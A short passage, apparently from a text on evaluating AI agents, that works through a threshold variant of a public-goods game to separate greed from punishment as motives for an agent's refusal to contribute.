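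The design has no threshold, but a researcher can add one to the tied version. Suppose the pool pays out only if it holds at least 60 tokens, and using all three switches counts as contributing 20. Bob and Carol always contribute fully, and Dan contributes nothing. The tested agent then earns 24 tokens if it contributes and 20 if it doesn't. In the ordinary pool, it would earn 24 and 36. If the agent has seen enough rounds to know what the probes do and still refuses to contribute, greed can't be the reason, because it earns 4 tokens less by refusing. It might be punishing Dan, who loses 24 tokens, but Bob and Carol also lose 24 each.
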